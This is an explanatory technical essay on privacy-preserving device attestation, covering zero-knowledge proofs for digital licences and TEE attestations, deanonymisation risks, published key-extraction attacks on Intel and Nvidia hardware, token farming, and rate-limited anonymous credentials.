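Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, who work at Google, built their system for digital identity documents. Several US states, including California and Arizona, issue mobile driving licences in a standard format called mdoc. The state signs a file containing a public key from the holder's phone and a hash of each fact about the holder. To prove they are over 18, the holder reveals only that fact and the random value hashed with it. The phone's security chip also signs the request, which shows that nobody has copied the licence to another phone.

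This hides the holder's name and address, but the website also receives the state's signature and the phone's public key, which are the same on every visit. Two websites can therefore link the holder's visits, and the state can identify the holder if it works with either of them. The state could issue each person thousands of licences so that they never have to reuse one, but that would be cumbersome.

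In Frigo and shelat's scheme, the phone instead proves that it has a licence with a valid state signature, that the licence is in date and includes the fact "over 18", and that the phone's chip has signed the current request. The website learns which state's key to use, the "over 18" fact, the request and the time. The licence itself, the state's and chip's signatures, and the phone's key stay hidden.

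A Pixel 6 Pro took 1.17 seconds to make the proof and 0.68 seconds to check it. The proof is about 300 KB, according to eid-privacy's *Longfellow*, which describes the software library Google released for this system. Frigo and shelat report that two earlier systems based on standard signatures needed between 54 and 160 seconds.

Much of the improvement comes from doing the arithmetic in two number systems. ECDSA signatures are much easier to prove in the number system of their own elliptic curve, while SHA-256 hashes are almost ten times faster to prove in one based on binary numbers. The phone makes each part of the proof in the system where it is fastest, then shows that both parts used the same secrets. Hashing the licence is still the slowest step.

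Frigo and shelat also designed the system to suit a phone's limits. Their slides, *ZK Credentials from ECDSA* (2025), give a target of about 1 MB of code and data and less than half a gigabyte of memory. As a result, the website does more work. A rival system, Crescent, prepares each licence in advance so that later proofs need less computation. According to eid-privacy's *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025), that preparation took 140 seconds and 1.1 GB on a workstation processor, but is needed only once per licence.

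Many proof systems need a trusted setup, in which several parties generate public numbers together and destroy the secrets behind them. Anyone who reconstructed those secrets could forge proofs. Frigo and shelat considered it unrealistic to organise this setup among many licence issuers, so their system does without it. Their system relies only on a hash function, so a future quantum computer shouldn't be able to identify people from old proofs, though it could from DAA tags. A quantum computer could still forge the ECDSA signatures on the licences.

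An mdoc licence closely resembles a device attestation. The state corresponds to the manufacturer and "over 18" to an approved measurement, and in both cases the chip signs a fresh request. Intel's SGX attestations also use ECDSA, so similar zero-knowledge methods could make them anonymous without new chips.

Standards engineers are also working on a narrower tool that hides only the chip's signature and key. IETF's *schnorr type proofs of possession*, a set of slides from 2026, starts from the equation that every valid ECDSA signature satisfies:

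$$zK = \alpha G + Q$$

Here $Q$ is the phone's public key, $K$ is a random point the chip creates for each signature, and $G$ is a fixed public point. Anyone can calculate $\alpha$ from $K$ and the nonce. The phone reveals $K$, keeps $Q$ and $z$ secret, and uses Schnorr-type proofs to show that the equation holds. This would let existing phones prove that their chip took part while using a separate anonymous credential for everything else.

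### Proofs about device attestations

Several projects already put TEE attestations inside proofs, but usually for reasons other than privacy. Many cloud customers rely on a service to check attestations for them. Lu and Sun's *Trustless Attestation Verification With Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a TikTok project in which that service proves it checked them correctly, so customers don't have to trust it.

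Espresso Systems' *ZK Attestation Verification* describes a system for verifying Amazon Nitro enclave attestations on a blockchain. Espresso Systems switched to zero-knowledge proofs after an upgrade changed the blockchain's fees and made direct checks infeasible. *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* proposes similar proofs for Intel's SGX attestations, because the Ethereum blockchain lacks some of the cryptographic functions needed to check them directly. Whether these systems hide the device depends on which values the proof makes public.

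Espresso Systems generates its proofs with SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). As *zk-X509* (2026) explains, a zkVM runs an ordinary program and produces a short proof that it ran correctly. So programmers can reuse existing certificate-checking code instead of writing thousands of constraints by hand. SP1 also has built-in shortcuts for SHA-256 and RSA, which many certificates use.

If proving is too slow for the owner's device, the owner could pay a company to do it. But the company would then see the original attestation, including the serial number, and would be in much the same position as a privacy CA.

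*Enabling SSI-Compliant Use of EUDI Wallet Credentials through Trusted Execution Environment* (2026) proposes keeping this work in the owner's identity wallet. The wallet proves that a genuine SGX enclave produced a credential, and a program on a blockchain checks the proof. The blockchain stores the result permanently, which could create a new trail even if the proof is anonymous.

*PIRANHAS* (Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues, 2026) describes an attestation scheme designed for anonymity from the start. The manufacturer gives each device a secret key and calculates in advance the device's correct answers to a long series of challenges. It puts commitments to the answers in a Merkle tree, signs the root and stores the result on the device. When a challenge is published, a trusted component in the device calculates the answer. The rest of the device then proves that the answer is in some tree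 that the manufacturer signed, without revealing which tree.

The proof includes a tag calculated from the challenge. If a device answers the same challenge twice, the tags match, so it can't pass as several devices. Its tags for different challenges look unrelated. This works much like a DAA basename that changes with every challenge.

| System | What it proves | Hardware | Time to make | Time to check | Size |
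|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frigo and shelat | The holder of a licence is over 18 | Pixel 6 Pro | 1.17 s | 0.68 s | About 300 KB |
| Hofmann and colleagues, UltraHonk software | A genuine device gave the expected answer | MacBook Pro (M4) | 0.305 s | 0.031 s | 14.5 KB |
| Hofmann and colleagues, Plonky2 software | Same | MacBook Pro (M4) | 1.3 s | 0.0027 s | 145 KB |
| Hofmann and colleagues, Plonky2 software | Same | Raspberry Pi 4 | 12.3 s | 0.056 s | 145 KB |

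UltraHonk did not run on the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, but Hofmann and colleagues estimate that it would take about 2.5 seconds. Their proofs are smaller and quicker to check than those of Frigo and shelat, who prioritized proving time on the phone. Hofmann and colleagues could also choose hashes and signatures that suit the proof system, whereas Frigo and shelat had to use those already on the licences.

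The drawback is that the manufacturer has to prepare every device. One challenge an hour for ten years would require about 88,000 answers per device. The manufacturer calculates these from the device's expected state, so a software update that changes the state would presumably require a new set. The basic scheme also protects anonymity only if the manufacturer is honest, although Hofmann and colleagues describe an extension that removes this assumption.

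Certificates often come in chains, in which the manufacturer certifies a factory key that certifies the chip. The chain's length could hint at who made the device. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, hide the length by having each new link add to a single proof that covers all the earlier ones. They designed this for people who delegate financial rights, but chips could use the same technique. The proof was about 7.3 KB and took 36 milliseconds to check at every length they tested, up to 16 links. A version intended to withstand quantum computers produced proofs of 158 KB.

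### Proving what an AI system computed

All these proofs concern a few signatures and hashes. A server that has spent a month training a model can attest to its state with as little computation as one that has just been switched on, because the proof covers only the signed statement.

Proving the AI computation itself would remove the need to trust the chip's report, but the proof would have to cover every step of the calculation. Gloria Z reports that proving in zero knowledge that a particular model produced an output slows the model by several orders of magnitude. At three orders of magnitude, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours, and at four it would take more than a day. Checking a limit on training this way would require proving an entire training run.

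Imamura rejects zero-knowledge proofs for software audits because their computational overhead grows with the complexity of the work, whereas a TEE runs the same work with a roughly constant slowdown.

Proofs about an AI system's records take much less computation. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a way for customers to check that an AI company has charged them for the right number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. For a request involving eight calls to a small model, producing the proofs immediately took 1.2 seconds. Postponing the proofs until an audit cut the delay to under 9 milliseconds. The proofs show that the charges match the recorded token counts, but not that the model did the work.

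A practical compliance check would therefore probably use hardware to measure the computation and a zero-knowledge proof to hide who owns the hardware. The verifier would still have to trust the hardware. If an attacker extracts a chip's key and signs a false measurement, the signature is valid, and so is a zero-knowledge proof that the signature is valid.

Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from current TEEs by tapping the connection to the computer's memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs to enforce AI rules. A zero-knowledge proof can't reduce that problem, because it starts from a signature that the hardware has already made.

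## How could an owner still be identified?

Rudolph (2007), in *Covert Identity Information in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, pointed out that an issuer can identify a DAA user by giving that user a public key that nobody else has. This doesn't require breaking any of the cryptography.

### An anonymity set of one

A DAA issuer has two levels of key. An outside certification authority certifies the issuer's long-term key. The issuer uses that key to certify shorter-term keys, which it uses to make the TPMs' certificates. In the TPM standard, the chip calculates its secret $f$ from a seed and the long-term key, so the issuer can replace a shorter-term key without forcing every TPM to change its secret. But nothing limits how many shorter-term keys the issuer creates.

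An issuer could create a separate key pair for each TPM that joins. It sees the TPM's endorsement key during the join, so it can record which TPM received which issuer key. A verifier needs the issuer's public key to check a signature, and may get it from the owner's computer. If the verifier then passes that key to the issuer, the issuer can look up the TPM's endorsement key. The signature hides the TPM only among those that share its issuer key, and in this case no others do. The owner can't tell from the public key that it was created for a single TPM.

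Leung, Chen and Mitchell (2007), in *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, replied that an issuer would struggle to do this to many people. An honest verifier that logged the keys it received would soon notice an issuer with thousands of them. If verifiers get the keys from a public directory instead, anyone can count them. A colluding verifier would also have to guess which key to use, and with a million keys, it might need a million attempts to check one signature.

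This reply is much weaker if the issuer wants to track only one person, because it then needs just one key for the target and another for everyone else. Leung and colleagues accept that this would be hard to detect, although an honest verifier might become suspicious of a key that hardly anyone uses. But any new key has few users at first, and an honest verifier won't see the target's key if the target never visits it.

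One remedy is for an outside authority to certify both levels of key, which means trusting that authority to refuse an issuer that asks for too many keys. Leung and colleagues also propose an auditor. Each TPM would report which key it had received, and the auditor would publish the number of TPMs per key. In their example, one of an issuer's keys has 2,000 users and another has 10, so an owner can see that the second offers little anonymity. The TPMs could identify themselves to the auditor by their endorsement keys, but that would give another organisation a list of devices. If they reported anonymously with DAA signatures, the issuer could inflate the count by certifying secrets for TPMs that don't exist.

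Security keys for website logins carry attestation certificates. Industry guidance requires at least 100,000 devices to share each certificate, but some products have had a different one in every device. Chromium's *Security Keys* names three, including older models of the HyperFIDO Mini. Two websites that received the same unique certificate could have linked the owner's accounts. Until version 66, Chrome's older interface passed these certificates to websites without asking the owner. Since version 67, Chrome has withheld the unique ones unless an employer's policy allows them. An owner with only one security key could not have discovered the problem, because finding it required comparing several keys.

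### Checking that everyone has the same key

Privacy Pass has the same weakness. A blind signature prevents the issuer from matching a token to a request, but each token is valid under only one key. If an issuer gives one phone its own key, a cooperating website can recognise that phone's tokens. The IETF's Privacy Pass architecture therefore advises clients to limit how many issuer keys they accept and to check that other clients have received the same ones.

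*Key Consistency and Discovery* (Davidson, 2023) surveys ways to make that check. A phone could get the issuer's key from a cache that serves many people. Because the cache might collude with the issuer, the phone could compare answers from several caches run by different organisations. Or it could request the key from the issuer again through Tor, which hides who is asking, so the issuer would have trouble giving the target the same special key twice.

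Issuers could also publish their keys in a permanent public log, where anyone could look for suspicious ones. This protects users only if their software checks the log. Website certificates have a similar log, but Davidson notes that most software accepts a certificate without first checking the proof that it is in the log.

Even if everyone sees the same list of keys, the issuer may still be able to single people out. The IETF's *draft-pw-privacypass-in-band-consistency* warns that if the list can contain any number of keys, each client could receive a different one. An issuer that replaces its key every hour also sorts its users by the hour in which they requested tokens. A minimum lifetime for keys would prevent this, but would give a thief longer to use a stolen key.

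In a 2023 draft that has since expired, Davidson found no general-purpose log for such keys and doubted whether any existing anonymity network could handle the traffic if Privacy Pass became widespread.

The set of issuers that have approved a phone can also help a website identify it. If five issuers use different checks, the website can request a token from each and see which ones the phone has. There are 32 possible combinations, and a rare one could identify the phone even if every issuer gives all its users the same key. The phone can guard against this by limiting how many issuers it will use for any one website.

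### When the issuer and verifier share a name

Smyth and colleagues found a way for corrupt administrators to identify DAA users without special keys. The original protocol calculated the base for the issuer's join tag the same way as the base for a verifier's basename, so an issuer and a verifier with the same name would receive the same tag.

In the earlier toy example, the TPM's secret is 7. If the issuer's name produces the base 2, the issuer receives the tag 13 and can record it beside the endorsement key. When the owner later visits a shop that uses the same name, the shop also receives 13, and the issuer's records link that tag to the laptop. The attack doesn't work if the laptop uses a random base for the shop.

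The shared name wouldn't necessarily look suspicious. An online service might certify customers' devices when they register and check them at each visit, and it would naturally use its own name for both. Smyth and colleagues thought it unrealistic to make users keep track of separate names, or to set up a worldwide authority to assign them.

In the proposed solution, the device hashes the name together with a 0 during join and a 1 when it signs. The two different bases, for example 2 and 3, then give the tags 13 and 2, which the issuer can no longer match.

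*Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015) later tested the protocol with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks automatically. Under the paper's definition of privacy, an attacker who controls the issuer and can see signatures from two devices must be unable to tell which of them made a new signature. ProVerif found an attack on the original RSA-based protocol and confirmed that the corrected version met the definition.

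The analysis also showed that an outsider watching the network can match the tags if the issuer and verifier share a name and the outsider can see which device is joining. Encrypting the join messages would stop an eavesdropper but not a corrupt issuer.

ProVerif's result does not rule out every attack on a real device, because the model assumes perfect cryptography and treats the TPM and its host as a single honest machine. The original protocol also had a security proof, yet it still contained this flaw.

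### Chips that leak through their signatures

A chip with a backdoor can leak its identity through the random numbers in its signatures, as with the nonce in the faulty TPM 2.0 fix. The chip could encrypt its serial number under a key known only to its maker, then use the result in place of a random number.

Faonio, Fiore and colleagues describe two other methods in *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID*. The chip could leave the factory with a secret its maker knows, which would let the maker recognise the chip's tags. Alternatively, the chip could join honestly and later switch to a different secret and certificate that the maker had built in.

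The eventual fix for TPM 2.0 relies on randomness from the host, which makes sense when different companies make the TPM and the main processor. But with SGX, both parts are on the same Intel chip, so an owner who distrusts one has little reason to trust the other.

Faonio and colleagues therefore put the defence outside the chip, in what they call a sanitizer, which every message from the chip passes through. It could be a separate processor from another manufacturer or a program on a company's network gateway.

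1. During join, the sanitizer adds its own randomness to the chip's secret, so the maker can't know the secret in advance. It also randomises the messages that the chip sends to the issuer.
2. When the chip signs something, it attaches an extra proof that it is still using the secret from join.
3. The sanitizer checks this proof and removes it. It then converts the signature into a different valid signature on the same message, which destroys anything hidden in the original random numbers.

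The sanitizer holds no secret keys, so reading its memory doesn't help an attacker forge signatures. An owner can also connect several sanitizers in a row, and the protection holds if at least one uses good random numbers that the attacker doesn't know.

A basic signature in the new design contains 28 group elements, compared with 8 in the original EPID. But each entry on the signature revocation list adds only 2 elements instead of 5, so the new signatures are shorter once the list has at least seven entries. The design can't make Intel's newer ECDSA attestations anonymous, because those identify the platform openly.

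A chip can also leak its secret by accident. In 2018, Dall, De Micheli and colleagues found in *CacheQuote* that Intel's EPID software for SGX partly revealed the length of one of its random numbers through its use of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. In a Schnorr-type answer, $s = r + cx$, the random number $r$ hides the secret $x$. Someone who knows that $r$ was unusually short can estimate $cx$ closely, and can work out $x$ by combining enough of these estimates.

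The researchers recovered part of a laptop's attestation key this way. A malicious attestation service could use it to link the laptop's signatures. The attack required control of the laptop's operating system and access to signatures that Intel's software encrypted for the attestation service. Intel ran the only such service the researchers knew of, so in practice only Intel could have used the attack. They reported the flaw to Intel in January 2018. The usual fix is software that performs the same steps whatever the random number is.

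### The rest of the visit

A website that receives an anonymous attestation also sees an IP address and a time, and often an account login. *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy*, a 2024 Internet Architecture Board document, describes how to divide this information between companies. For example, a relay that sees who sent a request but can't read it can forward it to a gateway, which decrypts the request without seeing the sender's address.

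A message's contents may identify its sender even if the IP address is hidden. A browser's error report, for example, might include the owner's email address. Anonymous attestation likewise can't hide someone who then logs in under their own name. Browsers can also help identify people by reusing one encrypted connection for several websites, which saves time but lets the server link the visits. Using separate connections would prevent this but might slow page loading.

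Timing can link a request to its sender even when it passes through a relay, because the request usually leaves the relay shortly after entering it. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed a Google service that processes AI requests from phones and hides their IP addresses with a relay. They found that timing might identify users under particular conditions, but rated the flaw as hard to exploit. Google acknowledged the risk as theoretical and said that traffic from many users made it difficult to match requests to people. This protection would presumably be weaker when few people were using the service. Padding messages or generating fake traffic would also help, but the Internet Architecture Board says services rarely do this because it can be very expensive.

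Purchase records could identify the owner before the device sends any attestation. The manufacturer may know which shop received a device, and the shop may know whose card paid for it. A DAA issuer or a Privacy Pass attester sees the device's permanent identity, so it could find the buyer's name if it obtained those records, but a verifier that sees only an anonymous signature can't look up the sale. Paying cash would avoid the card record, and the shop could delete the link between the serial number and the buyer once the warranty expired.

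### How ordinary details shrink the crowd

Websites can also narrow the search with details that seem harmless on their own. Take an anonymity set of 1,000,000 devices and three details that a website can see, such as the time zone, the screen size and the model of graphics chip. Suppose that 1 device in 50 shares each detail with the owner's, and that the three are independent. The first detail leaves 20,000 candidates, the second leaves 400, and the third leaves about 8:

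$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{50} = 8$$

With a fourth detail of the same kind, there would be about an 85% chance that no other device matched.

In practice, these details are often related. If every device with a certain screen size has the same graphics chip, learning the chip doesn't narrow the search, and the three details leave 400 candidates instead of 8. People with unusual equipment are much easier to find, since a single detail shared by only 1 device in 10,000 leaves 100 candidates.

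The attestation itself may reveal some of these details, such as the manufacturer's DAA group or the firmware version. A zero-knowledge proof can hide those, but it doesn't prevent the browser from reporting the screen size. Browsers can reduce the problem by reporting broader categories. If 1 device in 5 shared each of the three details, about 8,000 candidates would remain.

It is hard to know when a device has revealed too much. The Internet Architecture Board calls this an open problem and cites cases in which supposedly anonymous data turned out to identify people, including the US Census Bureau's simulated attack on its own 2010 census.

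### Where mathematics stops helping

Mathematical techniques can prevent leaks inside the protocol. The extra 0 or 1 in the hash stops an issuer from matching join tags, and a sanitizer can remove a serial number hidden in a signature. Software can also compare keys to find distinctive ones, but someone independent of the issuer has to run the caches or the log.

No current protocol can guarantee that two companies aren't sharing records. The Internet Architecture Board recommends contracts that forbid logging and sharing, with audits for compliance. A critic of an earlier draft objected in the mailing-list discussion *Possible IAB Adoption of draft-kpw-iab-privacy-partitioning* that, in current deployments, the two proxy operators that must not collude have a contract with each other. Finding more independent operators is difficult because relays, like Privacy Pass issuers, hide people better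 when there are only a few large ones.

Separation is weaker still when one company runs most of the system. Anderson and colleagues praised Google's protections against rogue employees but concluded that Google as a whole could still choose to expose users' data. If it did, a targeted person's only protection would be their hidden IP address.

Purchase records and connection logs exist outside the attestation protocol, so limits on them have to come from law or company policy. A law could require companies to delete connection logs quickly and forbid them to match purchase records with attestations, although a later government could change that law.

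## How could a cheater hide behind the anonymity?

Anything that prevents a verifier from recognising an honest owner also prevents it from recognising a cheat. A thief who extracts one processor's attestation key can copy it into software and run that software on any number of machines. If attestations carried ordinary certificates, a verifier that received the same one from 5,000 addresses in an afternoon would suspect copying. Unlinkable signatures hide the fact that the attestations share a key, so the copies would look like 5,000 genuine devices.

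Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX. In *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, they concluded that a single leaked key puts the trustworthiness of all SGX machines in doubt until Intel revokes it.

Zero-knowledge attestation could cause the same problem on newer chips, which identify themselves openly. Since the proof hides the chip's certificate, a thief could use one stolen key to make any number of proofs that seem unrelated. To prevent this, the proof would need something like the tag in PIRANHAS, which repeats if a device answers the same challenge twice.

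### Keys extracted from Intel processors

In 2020, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues extracted an EPID key by running software on the target machine, in an attack called SGAxe. They set up a Twitter bot that would attest to anything people tweeted at it. *CacheOut and SGAxe* reports that the bot signed more than 100 attestations within two hours, and that the key was still trusted a month after the paper was published. The researchers marked the attestations in a way that prevented real abuse.

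A false attestation can give an attacker access to secrets meant only for genuine enclaves. The messaging app Signal, for example, used SGX to limit how many times anyone could guess a user's PIN, which might have only four digits. Van Schaik and colleagues explain that an attacker who had already broken into Signal's servers could use a stolen key to pass off an ordinary program as another Signal enclave. The real enclaves would then send it the data they were protecting.

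The Hacker News (2020) reports that Intel had already fixed the underlying flaw and would invalidate all previously signed attestation keys. Intel couldn't know whose keys had leaked, so honest owners needed new ones too. They first had to install an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues studied six manufacturers in *SoK* and found that, after a flaw became public, a typical manufacturer took 52 days to provide updates for half of its affected products.

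Intel allows services a grace period after such a fix, because rejecting every machine without the update could shut out a large share of a service's users. But a thief can keep using a stolen key during that period.

Some services accept outdated machines for much longer. PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, accepted attestations from machines with known flaws. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues used a key from one such machine to obtain the keys that decrypt the discs, without running PowerDVD's enclave on SGX hardware. Brickell and Li had described a very similar theft when they explained why EPID needed better revocation.

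In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could extract the key from even a fully updated machine. An attack called WireTap took under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The attack worked on servers with an older type of memory.

The TEE.fail attack, disclosed four weeks later, cost about the same and worked on newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster* that it extracted keys from Intel machines with the highest trust status. An attacker can use those keys to sign false attestations for both SGX and TDX, Intel's system for protecting whole virtual machines. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack would cost about $170,000.

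The attack also affects graphics processors, which matter most for limits on AI. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that Nvidia's protection for its graphics processors relies on protected virtual machines like Intel's. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running work with no protection.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that SGX and TDX are still not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Excluding physical attacks may be reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own servers, but under a compliance check, the person with physical access to the chip may be the one who wants to cheat.

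### Could Intel have revoked the bot's key under EPID?

The TEE.fail researchers also ran a bot that produced false attestations, this time with one of the newer ECDSA keys. Intel announced in a forum post that it had updated its certificate revocation lists so that the bot's attestations would fail. It told verifiers to make sure their list was from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after its security announcement. Anyone using an older list would still accept the bot's attestations, including people who used the sample checking tool supplied with it.

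EPID would also have let Intel revoke the key. Since the bot answered the public, Intel could have obtained one of the bot's signatures and added it to the signature revocation list. The researchers could also have given Intel the key itself.

Revocation might even have taken effect faster under EPID. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* explains that customers had to ask Intel's service whether each EPID attestation was valid. Under ECDSA, customers check attestations themselves using data they download occasionally, so their revocation list may be out of date. The 2020 bot's key still stayed trusted for a month. Van Schaik and colleagues attribute the delay to the wait for BIOS updates, but EPID's cryptography would have let Intel exclude that one key sooner.

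A thief who keeps the stolen key secret would be much harder to catch under EPID with random bases, because no verifier could notice the same certificate appearing repeatedly and report it to Intel.

Chuang and colleagues report that, after TEE.fail, several blockchain projects are introducing checks that a server is in a secure data centre, or accepting only processors on an approved list. An approved list of individual processors requires each processor to identify itself, which EPID was designed to avoid.

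### Renting out a genuine device

A cheater can also leave the key inside a genuine device and have that device answer for others. Suppose someone owns 1,000 processors and only one complies with a rule. Whenever a verifier challenges one of the other 999, software on that processor forwards the challenge to the compliant one and returns its answer. If the attestations are unlinkable, the verifier counts 1,000 compliant processors. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because the compliant processor signs it on demand.

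Chuang and colleagues similarly presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. One defence is to have the device attest to the key that encrypts its connection to the verifier. A cheater would then have to pass the whole connection through the genuine device, which makes large-scale relaying harder but not impossible.

Anonymous tokens are even easier to pass on, because a device's owner can collect them and sell them later. A website can require a new token for each visit, but a seller who responds quickly enough can still supply one.

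The device's owner may not know about the sale. *Google broke reCAPTCHA for de-googled Android users*, a forum thread that anonymousiam started in May 2026, discusses a system in which people scan a code with their phones to show they are human. One commenter suggested that a popular website could show visitors codes copied from another site, then use their scans to let bots into that site. Others replied that the phone could display the name of the site requesting the check, although some people would ignore it.

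Cheaters can also buy their own devices. A commenter who had run a small phone farm paid $130 per phone, so 1,000 phones would cost $130,000. If each phone could earn 100 tokens a day, the farm would produce 36.5 million in a year, at a hardware cost of about a third of a cent per token. A limit of ten tokens a day per phone would raise that to about 3.6 cents. This might deter a spammer, but not someone selling expensive concert tickets.

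### Is this why companies avoid blind signatures?

One commenter in the thread claimed that remote attestation doesn't use blind signatures because they would be "farmable". If Google records which device received each temporary key, it can buy an attestation from a seller, trace it to a phone and ban that phone. A blind signature would remove that link, so the attester couldn't tell which phone had obtained a token offered for sale, though it could still ban a phone that requested too many tokens.

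This is a real disadvantage, but there is no good evidence that it explains companies' decisions. The claim that it does comes from a pseudonymous commenter, not from Google. Apple uses blind signatures in a commercial service and deals with farming by counting each device's requests before the issuer signs them. When Intel closed its EPID service, it cited ageing products and a focus on newer ones. Companies may have other reasons to prefer attestations that identify the device, including simpler software and easier revocation.

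### One basename per period

A verifier can limit cheating without learning a device's name if it can tell when the same device comes back too often. DAA allows this if the basename combines the verifier's name with the date, because a device's tag then stays the same all day. Ge and Tate, in *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices*, add that the verifier can adjust how long the tag stays the same to detect suspicious use.

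The device has to calculate the base itself. Lueks, Alpár and colleagues show in *Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers* how a dishonest verifier could otherwise link a device's tags from different days. In the earlier toy example, where the device's secret is 7 and the arithmetic keeps remainders after division by 23, Monday's base of 2 gives the tag 13. On Tuesday, the verifier could supply $2^3 = 8$ as a seemingly new base, and the device would return $8^7 = 12$. Since $13^3$ is also 12, the verifier would know that the same device had returned. Calculating the base as a hash of the name and date prevents this, because nobody knows how one day's base relates to the next. The device also has to check the date, or the verifier could claim that it was still Monday.

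Using one base per period also makes revocation faster. In Lueks and colleagues' scheme, an authority that knows the revoked secrets calculates their tags for each verifier and period. If a broken device's secret is 5, the verifier receives the tag $2^5 = 9$ for Monday and rejects any device that presents it. The verifier only has to look up each tag, however long the list is, and honest devices don't have to prove anything about other devices' signatures.

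That matters if revocation is common. Lueks and colleagues report that Belgium's list of revoked identity cards had more than 375,000 entries, for just over 10 million citizens. At Brickell and Li's rate of 10 milliseconds per entry, an EPID device would need about an hour to sign against a list that long.

Revocation requires somebody to know the secret. The owner of a lost card can report it, but a thief won't report a stolen key. Lueks and colleagues therefore describe an optional agent that keeps everyone's secrets and releases one when it receives evidence of abuse. That agent could link any owner's visits, even if the owner had done nothing wrong.

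### A fixed number of anonymous uses

With one basename per day, a website can link all the visits a device makes that day. A method called $k$-times anonymous authentication avoids this by giving each device $k$ different tags per period. The website can't link the tags to each other, but a device that has used all of them has to repeat one.

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a design from engineers at Apple and Cloudflare, works this way. Suppose a website allows three visits a day.

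1. The device shows the issuer that it is genuine and receives a credential on its secret, 7, without revealing the secret.
2. On Monday, the device hashes the website's name and the date to get a base, here 2.
3. It picks a counter value $i$ that it hasn't used that day, from 0, 1 and 2, and calculates the tag

$$T = B^{1/(f+i)}$$

where $B$ is the base and $f$ is the secret. In the toy example, exponents repeat every 11 steps, so $1/7$ means 8, because $7 \times 8 = 56$, which is 1 more than a multiple of 11. The first tag is therefore $2^8 = 3$.

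4. The device proves in zero knowledge that it holds a credential on the secret in the tag, and that its counter value is below 3.
5. The website checks the proof and accepts the visit if it hasn't received the same tag that day.

| Counter | Monday's tag (base 2) | Tuesday's tag (base 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 |

On Monday, the website receives the tags 3, 13 and 9. With numbers of realistic size, the website has no practical way to tell whether the tags came from one device or three. If the device tries a fourth visit that day, it has to reuse one of those tags, and the website refuses the visit. A thief who copies the credential onto 1,000 machines still gets only three visits a day in total at that website, and shares them with the real owner.

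The issuer must give each device only one credential per period, or a cheater could get around the limit by asking for more. Only someone with the issuer's secret key can check an ARC credential, so ARC best suits websites that issue their own credentials or work closely with an issuer. At the end of 2025, ARC was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

Other versions identify anyone who exceeds the limit. The usual method comes from electronic cash. With each use, the device multiplies a hidden number, which depends on the counter, by a random challenge from the verifier, then adds its identity number and sends the result. If the identity is 5, the hidden number is 3 and the challenge is 2, the device sends 11, which could fit any identity. If it reuses the counter and the new challenge is 4, it sends 17. The answers differ by 6 and the challenges by 2, so the hidden number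 must be 3 and the identity 5.

This would help an issuer find a chip whose key a thief has overused, which EPID can't do. But it could also expose honest owners by mistake. If someone restored a phone from an old backup, the phone might lose its record of which counters it had used and reuse one, which would identify its owner. Keeping the counters in a security chip that backups can't overwrite would avoid this.

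*Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that should withstand quantum computers. Each service sets its own limit on how many times a user can authenticate anonymously, and it can also exclude a user who hasn't reached that limit. Anyone with the service's log and the list of members can identify a user who goes over the limit, but nobody can falsely accuse a user of doing so.

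### Limits on Privacy Pass tokens

Apple can already limit how many tokens a device obtains in total, but it can't set a separate limit for each website because it doesn't know which website a token is for. An earlier IETF draft on rate-limited tokens addresses this by dividing the job between the attester and the issuer. The device encrypts the website's name so that only the issuer can read it. The attester receives a code that is the same each time the device requests a token for that website but doesn't reveal which website it is. The issuer tells the attester the website's limit, and the attester counts the device's requests against it.

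The attester therefore learns more than it does with basic tokens. It might see that a phone requested 40 tokens for one unnamed website and two for another. If the first website later shared its records, the attester could look for visits at matching times. This draft was also still unfinished at the end of 2025.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), a draft from engineers at Google, replaces the count with a balance. A device might receive a token worth 100 credits. To spend 5, it reveals the token's serial number and proves that the hidden balance is at least 5. The issuer then signs a new token for the remaining 95 without seeing the balance. Copying the token doesn't add credits, because the issuer accepts each serial number only once. This suits services where some requests use more credits than others, but the device must wait for each new token before spending again.

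### How much privacy does a limit cost?

The burden on the owner depends on the length of the period and the number of uses allowed. Suppose an owner visits a website six times a day, and a thief has copied the key from the owner's device. In the table, an apparent visitor is a tag that the website can't link to any other tag.

| Rule | Apparent visitors from one key in 30 days | Visits the website can link |
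|---|---|---|
| Random base every time | Unlimited | None |
| New basename every hour | 720 | Those in the same hour |
| New basename every day | 30 | 6 at a time |
| Permanent basename | 1 | All 180 |
| 10 anonymous uses a day | 300 | None |
| 3 anonymous uses a day | 90 | None, but it refuses half the owner's visits |

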